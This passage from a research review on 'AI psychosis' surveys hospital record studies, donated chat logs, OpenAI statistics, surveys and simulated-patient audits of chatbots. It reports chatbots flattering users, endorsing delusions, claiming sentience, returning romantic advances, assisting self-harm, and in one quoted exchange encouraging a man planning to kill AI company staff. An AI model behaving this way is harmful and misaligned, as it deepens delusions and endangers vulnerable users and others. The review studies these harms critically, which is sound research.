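- Object: the person has delusions about the chatbot, such as that it is conscious or is persecuting them.

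The distinction affects whether restricting the chatbot is likely to help. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. He also describes a person who has been managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. In this case the chatbot is an amplifier, and restricting it seems much more likely to help.

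Real cases are harder to sort into the four roles. The description Torous gave in the interview requires only that a person in a catalyst case has no history of psychotic illness, so Ms. A, who had never been psychotic, could count. But the paper's definition requires the person to be "previously healthy", and she had depression and anxiety. ChatGPT was also an object of her delusions during her relapse. For the 19-year-old, the chatbot was presumably an amplifier, but the most concrete harm was that he skipped his medication, which none of the four roles specifically covers.

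### The Danish records

Case reports can't show how common any of this is, because doctors publish the cases they find striking. To look more widely, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million notes from the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, which they had asked ChatGPT to supply.

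The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of these 38. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including patients who had asked about methods, and five involved eating disorders. Smaller numbers of patients had problems such as mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessions.

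The eating disorder and OCD cases show that clinicians have seen patients use chatbots in the ways the theories describe, which is useful because those theories had little evidence behind them. However, privacy rules kept the researchers from publishing details of individual cases, so it's unclear how much sycophancy contributed. A patient who used a chatbot to fixate on calories, for instance, might have done the same with a calorie-counting app.

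The researchers also found notes on 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and on another 20 who used them for practical tasks. Nobody measured whether these patients got better. A chatbot that relieves loneliness could also become a substitute for people, as the 19-year-old's did, and a short note might not show whether this had happened.

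Østergaard regards the 38 cases as "the tip of the iceberg". In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says the team could find only what staff had written down. He attributes part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff. The researchers stress that the study does not establish cause and effect.

### The Vanderbilt records

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search, limited to psychosis, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. The researchers started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the patients' notes for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 people.

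The researchers divided the patients into three groups. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, whom the researchers classed as having "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. This last group is a helpful comparison because these patients resemble people with delusions about television, who have beliefs about a technology without conversing with it.

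| | Chatbot use that appeared to worsen psychosis | Ordinary AI use | Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 16 (94%) | 24 (86%) |

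The clearest difference is in the share of patients having their first episode. Age might explain some of the gap between 61% and 29%, since younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be newly ill. It explains the gap between 61% and 18% less well, because those two groups were of similar age, though the 18% represents only three people. Clinicians may also investigate a first episode more thoroughly. A doctor trying to explain why a young man has suddenly become psychotic has more reason to ask how he had been spending his time than a doctor treating someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years.

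Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, offers a psychological explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). She says people whose psychosis is just starting find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will readily give. Someone who has been through several episodes may already have an explanation from a doctor. Her explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

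Like Ms. A, many of the patients in a first psychotic episode already had a psychiatric history. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients must have taken it. By the same arithmetic, at least five of them had been in a psychiatric hospital before, presumably for something other than psychosis.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases using the four roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six (21%), a catalyst in three (11%) and a coauthor in none. One case fitted no role.

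No one has clinically validated this rating scale, so it is not known whether ratings based on notes would match ratings based on full interviews or the chats themselves. The raters agreed with each other 83% of the time, which shows some consistency but not accuracy. They may have identified no coauthors because they worked from clinicians' notes, which rarely describe how a story developed over many messages. A rater would need that detail to recognise the role. A rater with only a brief note about Shah and Morrin's patient might have called ChatGPT an amplifier, but the transcript gives fair grounds for calling it a coauthor, since ChatGPT even offered him branding advice for publicising his revelations.

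A person can have delusions about a chatbot without its replies having made anything worse, so some of the patients in the six "object" cases may have had more in common with the comparison group than the classification implies.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known for sycophancy, but that their study design can't establish causation. More people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of the problem.

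### Why the rates are hard to interpret

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. Most of those people did not have psychosis, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher, but Bergson and colleagues do not report how many patients had it. They say their estimate agrees with OpenAI's figures for signs of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT users, but a share of patients over three years is hard to compare with a share of users in a week.

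A bigger problem is that neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. Suppose two clinics each treat 1,000 people with psychosis, and a chatbot has worsened the illness of 20 people at each. One clinic asks every patient about chatbots and records 16 of the 20 cases. The other waits for patients to mention chatbots and records two. The recorded rates would be 1.6% and 0.2%, although the true rate at both clinics is 2%.

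Clinical notes seem to leave out much of patients' chatbot use. Only about 0.2% of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, whereas 30% of the outpatients Diel and colleagues surveyed in Essen had consulted one about their mental health. The groups differ in country, diagnosis and period, but those differences probably do not explain a hundredfold gap.

Clinicians are also more likely to record chatbot use when it seems to matter. A patient who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has little reason to tell a psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist has little reason to note it. The Vanderbilt team found 45 patients with psychosis and documented AI use, and in 28 of them (62%) the use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. Because of the selective recording, 62% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm users with psychosis.

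*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. A note that a patient "uses ChatGPT a lot" could describe someone who practises job interviews or someone who has spent a month decoding what they believe are messages from the dead.

Even perfect records of chatbot use would not show whether the use worsened a person's illness or the worsening illness led to the use. In both cases, the hospital doctor hears about weeks of heavy use followed by a crisis. The 19-year-old's doctors knew that his use grew only after he became psychotic because they were already seeing him.

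Dated messages would help because researchers could compare them with dated symptoms. Teams at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Such a study could show whether a belief appeared first in the patient's messages or in the chatbot's replies, but it couldn't show what would have happened to the patient without a chatbot.

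### The missing wave and the disputed label

Clinicians disagree about how much of this they are seeing. Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients at his clinic when he read about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that he was comfortable calling cases with AI as the catalyst "very rare". The Vanderbilt researchers, by contrast, began their study after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the *New York Times*, and *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises these accounts as overwhelmingly negative. Clinicians with a troubling case probably had more reason to respond to a newspaper than those with nothing to report.

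These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vanderbilt's 28 cases over 40 months average about one every six weeks, at a centre that treated more than 200,000 people. Staff who had never seen such a case before 2023 could easily notice the increase. But the cases are too infrequent to call a wave, and a psychiatrist at another hospital might see none for months.

The term "AI psychosis" is also disputed. Torous objects that people now apply it to any case that involves AI at all, which obscures the few patients whose psychosis a chatbot may have caused. He would rather ask whether the AI was the catalyst. The Vanderbilt team kept the term, and in their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they describe it as an "infrequent but real phenomenon". The records support the claim that clinicians sometimes see psychosis worsen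 alongside chatbot use, but they do not establish a new illness.

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) consider whether it should become a separate diagnosis. One argument in favour is that clinicians are more likely to look for a condition that has a name. Au Yeung and colleagues compare it to gaming disorder, whose inclusion in diagnostic manuals drew attention to problem gaming. An agreed definition would also let researchers count cases consistently across hospitals, and let regulators collect reports of harm as they do for the side effects of medicines.

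They also argue that the reported cases look unusual, because few involve hallucinations or disordered speech and the chatbot helps to build the delusion. This pattern is a weak basis for a diagnosis, because the cases so far are few and highly selected. There are also exceptions, since Aquilina's patient heard voices and Ms. A was disorganised when she reached hospital.

The strongest objection is that existing diagnoses already cover these patients. Ms. A left hospital with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, the 19-year-old had first-episode psychosis, and the man who took mushrooms had a substance-induced manic episode. In each case the doctors could treat the chatbot as a possible contributing factor, as they would a bereavement or a stressful job, without needing a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues share Sarma's concern that the term "AI psychosis" implies a cause, and add that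 it may stigmatise patients and could distract from harm to people with eating disorders or OCD. People might also start to interpret their own experiences through the label, perhaps after a chatbot suggests it.

Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. Their proposed questions cover which products a patient uses and at what hours, whether the patient is sleeping worse, and whether the chatbot has influenced important decisions. If the 19-year-old's clinic had asked him such questions at every visit, his doctors might have learned about Noah before he had gone through six weeks of treatment with little effect.

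## Chat logs, company statistics and users' own accounts

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who showed signs of delusions while using them. Clinical notes usually leave out such conversations. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

### Nineteen donated chat logs

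Some participants had responded to an online survey about whether chatbots could unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few more. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or contained no evidence of delusions. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

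Several of the delusions grew out of ordinary activities. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with the character. Another discussed physics with a chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third tried to test the belief that the chatbot was sentient by showing it articles that contradicted this. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". In some of the mathematical models, outside evidence can free a user from a delusion, but it did not help this user, who took it to the chatbot.

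To count such behaviour, Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". They could not read every message closely, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted each code, using the three preceding messages as context, and counted only high scores. People then labelled a sample of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Their labels matched Gemini's 78% of the time overall, but much less often for some codes than for others.

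| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages (average across participants) | Gemini's labels that people confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user or endorsed their views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |

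The figure for sentience therefore looks fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance could be far too high. Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way, but they count restating the user's words as sycophancy. Good listeners also restate what they hear, so the total overstates the amount of flattery.

Users endorsed delusions in about 15% of their messages, roughly half the chatbots' rate. The gap may partly reflect length, since a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question does. But it is still some evidence against the idea that the chatbots only echoed what people told them.

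After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely than usual to return it within three messages, and also more likely to claim sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. Moore and colleagues note that the romance might have kept people talking, or that people who were already absorbed might have been more likely to express romantic interest.

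Some users worked hard to keep "their" chatbot the same from one chat to the next. One asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into several new conversations and kept refining it. In effect, this user built a stored memory by hand. The chatbot wrote that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

### Replies to talk of suicide and violence

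Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two of the researchers checked each one. The team reported that the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

The chatbot responded worse to the 82 messages about harming other people, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged violence: a third of cases in their introduction and chart, and 17% in the body of the paper. In one exchange, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend said he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should "do it with her beside you".

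These percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers checked all the users' messages but relied on Gemini's labels for the replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini had labelled as assisting self-harm, and three of the ten it had labelled as assisting violence. The messages also came from very few people. Only three participants sent five or more messages about suicide, and only two sent that many about violence, so a single long crisis could shift the results considerably. The exchange about the AI company shows that such replies happen, but the logs don't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

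### What a sample of harmed users can show

All the logs came from people who reported harm or whose relatives did, and the researchers then kept only the cases with delusions. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, but a sample chosen this way can't show how common that is among ChatGPT's users.

The study also lacks a comparison group. If GPT-4o also praised ordinary users in 65% of its messages, praise might still have harmed these 19 people, but it could not explain why they became deluded when others did not. To find out, researchers would need to code the logs of people who used the same model just as heavily and stayed well. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot be used to tell delusional conversations from healthy ones.

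It is also unclear how many participants had a psychiatric condition beforehand, because the researchers had no official diagnoses. According to Gemini's labels, 15 of the 19 participants sent at least five messages saying that they had a mental disorder or thought they did. Some of these were self-diagnoses, and when people checked a sample of Gemini's labels, they confirmed only six of ten of this kind.

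### Who influenced whom

A simpler explanation than mutual belief amplification is that the user was becoming ill anyway and the chatbot just agreed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on chat logs from 19 people, using the same labels for whether each message endorsed a delusion.

Their statistical model gives every delusional message some influence on later ones, which fades as the conversation goes on. For the user's next message, it can be written like this:

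$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_H + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha_H$ is that user's baseline. The term $z_{CH}$ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and $z_{HH}$ is that of the user's own. Each new delusional message adds to the relevant $z$, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. The $\beta$s are the weights on these influences. A second equation models the chatbot's next message in the same way.

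The left-hand side is the log-odds. A typical user with no earlier delusional messages has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message, and adding 1 to the log-odds raises that to about 12%.

Mehta and colleagues first removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, which leaves the simpler explanation. The fit became clearly worse. What the chatbot had written helped to predict whether the user's next message would be delusional, even after the model had taken the user's own earlier messages into account. They then compared the four kinds of influence:

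| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Turns until it halves | Average addition to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but short-lived. If a man writes that he has been chosen, the chatbot may well agree straight away, but his message has little direct effect a few turns later. The chatbot's influence on him starts weaker but lasts longer. The largest average effect by far is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. An average level of earlier delusional messages from the chatbot raises the chance that its next message endorses a delusion from about 7% to 19%.

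The theories of sycophancy mostly left out the effect of a chatbot's own earlier replies. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced. A real chatbot also reads its previous replies and tends to stay consistent with them, so a delusion could persist in its answers even if the user said nothing delusional for a while. Mehta and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, perhaps by replaying real conversations.

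The results show which messages tended to come first, which is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment would give. Mehta and colleagues ruled out an experiment because provoking delusions in people would be unethical. If a conversation turned to prophecy, for example, both the user and the chatbot might write more delusional messages because of the topic, and the statistical model could count this as influence. The model has a separate baseline for each participant but not for each conversation, so a conversation that was about prophecy throughout could look like a chatbot influencing itself. The labelling may also have strengthened the apparent links, because Gemini was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one.

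Even so, this is better evidence for the loop than the earlier simulations, in which a language model played the user. The chatbots in these 19 cases probably did more than reflect their users, but that doesn't mean they caused the delusions.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

Donated logs leave out the great majority of users, and only the companies can search everyone's conversations. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week.

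The announcement does not state the number of users. Buck and Maheux give a figure of 700 million for July 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive has spoken of 800 million a week. The percentages then translate into these numbers of people:

| Signs in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | If 700 million | If 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 560,000 |
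| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 1.2 million |

The rows should not be added together, because some users show more than one kind of sign.

The numbers are large, but they measure distress that appears in chats, whatever its cause. A woman who writes that her neighbours are putting thoughts into her head counts towards the 0.07%, even if ChatGPT helps her by kindly telling her that nobody can do that and suggesting she call her sister. A man who has barely slept for a week while ChatGPT encourages his plans for a new company might not count if his messages read like ordinary business planning. The three categories also don't specifically cover someone with an eating disorder who gets help with extreme dieting, or someone with OCD who asks for reassurance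 40 times a day.

Rare signs are also hard to detect, and OpenAI acknowledges that its system must allow some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% rate, and about five of every seven flags would be false. The true error rate could be higher or lower, and the system will also miss people whose delusions sound plausible.

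OpenAI's 0.07%, or 70 people in every 100,000, is barely comparable with NIMH's range for new cases of psychosis in a year, even though it falls within that range. OpenAI's figure covers anyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania in a particular week, including people who have been ill for decades.

Hospital rates are also hard to compare with OpenAI's. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened, whereas OpenAI calculated its rate without judging what the chatbot did. A hospital in a city where few people with psychosis use ChatGPT could therefore record more cases of harm than one in a city where thousands do.

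To link the two kinds of evidence, someone would have to follow up the users whom OpenAI flags. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that turned out well. These cases would matter most because they could provide the comparison group that the donated logs lack.

### Users with early psychotic symptoms

Surveys reach people who have neither donated their chat logs nor been seen at a hospital. In Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans, those who scored high for psychosis risk used chatbots more often and were more likely to treat them as people in their lives. Among those who had used generative AI, 46% of the high scorers regarded it as a therapist, compared with 22% of the others, and 51% regarded it as a friend, compared with 29%.

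Buck and Maheux also asked about experiences that resemble delusions. A quarter of the high scorers agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of the rest.
 Seventeen percent of the high scorers and 3% of the rest agreed with the statement "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me".

These answers suggest that chatbots discuss suspicions with people who may be at risk of psychosis. They don't show how the chatbots responded, and a user might agree with the statement about being controlled after reading an accurate explanation of targeted advertising. The comparison is also partly circular, because the screening questionnaire picks out people with unusual or suspicious thoughts, who would probably agree with more suspicious statements on any subject. Buck and Maheux acknowledge this overlap and do not claim that the chatbots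 were doing harm or good overall.

### What people find helpful

Many people with psychiatric conditions say that chatbots help them. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety, OCD or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. One woman who was struggling with a family conflict faced a wait of four months or more for professional help, while ChatGPT was available at two in the morning.

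Others valued not feeling judged. One man admitted he had withheld things from his therapist that he could tell ChatGPT. Another said he would be too embarrassed to raise sexual anxiety with a counsellor or doctor, but could type it to Microsoft's Copilot. Several did not want to burden a friend or a sick parent.

Typing could also help people work out what they wanted to say. Participants described writing at their own pace and asking the chatbot to break tangled worries into steps. A psychiatrist quoted in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists' experiences, described a patient who wrote out a situation and the emotions it had caused, then asked ChatGPT to help organise those emotions rather than offer comfort. The psychiatrist said the patient could then express feelings that had been hard to put into words, and the symptoms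 improved. This is one doctor's account of one patient. The psychiatrists in the study tended to link limited use of this kind with benefits, and heavy use or over-reliance with worse symptoms and disrupted treatment. As in the hospital records, the worse symptoms might have come before the heavy use.

Benefits differ by condition too. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), an analysis of social media posts, describes neurodivergent people using chatbots to plan their days and manage routines. People with anxiety said that chatbots calmed them immediately, but some also described a cycle of asking for reassurance.

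Patients' comments in the survey by Diel and colleagues at the clinic in Essen show the same mixture. One patient used a chatbot to calm down during panic attacks. Another asked what swollen lymph nodes felt like and whether they could mean cancer. A third, who had bulimia, was using a chatbot to lose weight. The last two uses resemble the patterns that the theories predict for reassurance-seeking and eating disorders, although the comments do not include the chatbots' replies. Some patients had noticed the chatbots' agreeableness, and one complained that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before".

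Patients often don't tell their therapists that they use chatbots. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people recruited because they already used chatbots for that purpose, and 64% of those currently in psychological treatment had not told their therapist. If the Danish patients were similar, that would help to explain why so few of them had a chatbot mentioned in their notes.

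### The limits people set

The people whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed did not see chatbots as a replacement for care. Most said they would use one for everyday worries or loneliness, but would turn to a human if they were suicidal, traumatised or facing a complicated problem with other people. One woman said she would phone her doctor if she were actively suicidal. Several wanted control over what the chatbot remembered. "I like that it remembers, but I'd want to choose what it keeps," one said.

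Diel and colleagues asked chatbot users in Essen whether they had used one in what they considered a personal crisis, and 61% of those who answered said they had. One had done so while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". About two thirds of those who used a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful, but that does not necessarily mean it harmed them. The survey did not ask what the chatbot had replied, and one that refused to discuss suicide methods and gave the number of a crisis line might have seemed unhelpful to someone who wanted to talk.

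The two groups are different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the Essen patients' answers are better evidence about behaviour, because they were reporting what they had done, whereas the people interviewed on an ordinary day were predicting what they would do in a crisis.

These accounts also leave out most of the people at greatest risk of delusions. Only five of the 812 patients in Essen had a psychotic disorder, and two of them had used a chatbot for their mental health. Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder because episodes of losing touch with reality might have made their answers less reliable. This makes the findings hard to apply to people with these conditions. The limits that participants set depended on recognising that they were getting worse, and psychosis and mania often take away that ability. One participant who wanted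 guidelines for chatbots said that suicidal people might similarly lack the insight to accept that they need help.

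## Controlled tests with simulated patients and with volunteers

Donated chat logs show what chatbots wrote to people with delusions, but not what the same chatbots would have written to someone who was well. To make that comparison, researchers write the messages themselves or have an AI model play the patient. This method puts nobody at risk and lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it measures only the replies, not their effect on a person. A few randomised experiments have measured effects on volunteers, though none set out to recruit people with psychosis.

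### Psychotic messages and matched controls

For *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send to ChatGPT. The messages covered five kinds of symptom from an interview that clinicians use to assess psychosis risk: unusual beliefs, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication. For each message they also wrote a control of similar length and structure without the psychotic content. In late August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: the free version, GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying customers.

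The Washington Times (2026) quotes ChatGPT's replies to one pair of prompts. In the control prompt, a woman wanted to confront her husband about a possible affair, and ChatGPT told her it was sorry and that such situations can be painful. In the psychotic version, the user suspected that a man was not really himself, and ChatGPT offered to help "spot the clues" or plan a way to expose him. In another prompt, the user said a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity into a new era. According to David Gratzer, who reviewed the study in a weekly psychiatry newsletter, ChatGPT described this as an incredible and profound calling and drew up a list of priorities.

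Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). Shen and colleagues averaged the two scores and rounded down, so a reply that one clinician rated 0 and the other 1 counted as completely appropriate. The clinicians did not know which version of ChatGPT had written a reply, but they had to read the message it answered, so they could usually tell whether the message was psychotic. Knowing this may have made them stricter.

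The team reported its results as odds ratios, here with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of ChatGPT | All versions analysed together | Each version analysed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 25.84 (12.45 to 53.66) | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) |
| GPT-4o | – | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) |
| GPT-5 Auto | 8.53 (3.05 to 23.84) | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) |

The preprint's summary describes the free version's figure as "26 times more likely", and so does the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. Similarly, Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes GPT-5 Auto as giving worse replies at "nine times the rate". These are misreadings, because odds are not the same as probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't,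 so an odds ratio of 25.84 means:

$$\frac{p_{\text{psychotic}}}{1-p_{\text{psychotic}}} = 25.84 \times \frac{p_{\text{control}}}{1-p_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a reply falls short of completely appropriate. How many more bad replies this implies depends on how often the controls get one. The rates in the first column below are invented to show the effect:

| Controls with a bad reply | Psychotic messages with a bad reply | How many times as many |
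|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 21 |
| 5% | 58% | 12 |
| 10% | 74% | 7 |
| 20% | 87% | 4 |

If 5% of the controls received a bad reply, 26 times as many would be 130%, which is impossible. The free version still did very badly under any of these assumptions, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is far above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network, 2026) notes that this matters because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely than others to be poor, and so to use the free version. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But the confidence intervals for those two versions are wide, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

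In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganised messages got worse replies than messages expressing delusions. The result for disorganised messages fits Morrin and colleagues' idea that chatbots gloss over garbled messages.

### Five conditions and six aims

Shen and colleagues tested single messages about psychosis. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, tested whole conversations and several conditions, using an audit called SIM-VAIL. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played users with depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). Each user also had one of six aims:

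- to have a belief confirmed;
- to get permission for something risky, such as stopping medication;
- to get reassurance, or support for avoiding something frightening;
- to become close to the chatbot and rely on it;
- to have symptoms played down;
- to have an extreme state, such as suffering or manic energy, treated as admirable.

The five conditions and six aims make 30 kinds of patient. Each patient had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for "concerning behavior", and on 12 narrower measures such as encouraging dependence.

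| Simulated condition | Overall concern | Aims that the paper singles out as going worst |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Highest | Closeness to the chatbot |
| Mania | Highest | Having symptoms played down |
| Depression | Intermediate | Having an extreme state admired |
| Insecure attachment | Intermediate | None |
| OCD | Lowest | Closeness to the chatbot; permission for something risky |

In slides from March 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues report two more bad pairings of condition and chatbot behavior, which are admiring users with mania and playing down the symptoms of users with psychosis. They also report that the same chatbots behaved better with control users who had no such vulnerability.

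The combination of a user's condition and what they want from the chatbot matters more than the ranking of conditions. For example, a depressed user who asked for reassurance was fairly safe, but one who wanted their suffering admired was more likely to get replies that enabled self-harm. A chatbot given only the diagnosis would therefore miss much of the risk.

OCD's low score may not contradict the theory that reassurance keeps the illness going, because the headline score mostly measures harms such as reinforcing false beliefs and helping with risky acts. A single reassuring answer about a door handle involves neither. When Weilnhammer and colleagues looked at which kind of harm dominated, conversations involving OCD, depression and insecure attachment leaned towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance. Ten turns may also be too few to show the harm of asking the same question 40 times.

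Concern tended to rise as a conversation went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst, and both versions of Grok did especially badly with mania. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

To check the scores, the researchers recruited 27 doctors from the UK and the US to rate 375 of the exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written a reply or how the model judge had scored it. Their ratings agreed strongly with the judge's, and they found the simulated messages broadly realistic. Ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. Six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who had helped to design the simulated patients, separately rated a third of the conversations. According to the slides, the agreement between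 this psychiatrist and the judge was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

The University of Oxford cautions that the audit deliberately put chatbots under pressure, so its results are not an estimate of how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. A real user with mania might mostly ask a chatbot about everyday things, such as recipes.

SIM-VAIL has no patient with an eating disorder. In a short conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues (2026) sent five chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a request from a user who weighed 53 kilograms, felt fat and wanted to lose weight urgently. All five warned about rapid weight loss and recommended a nutritionist, but they also supplied a diet of 500 calories a day. Only two refused when the user asked to go down to 300. This somewhat supports the theory that a chatbot can go along with a dangerous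 goal while getting its facts right, but the abstract covers only one scripted user, and the replies could vary a good deal with the wording.

### Equal distress, with and without a delusion

People with delusions are often also frightened or miserable, so a chatbot may reply badly to them because of the distress rather than the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects.

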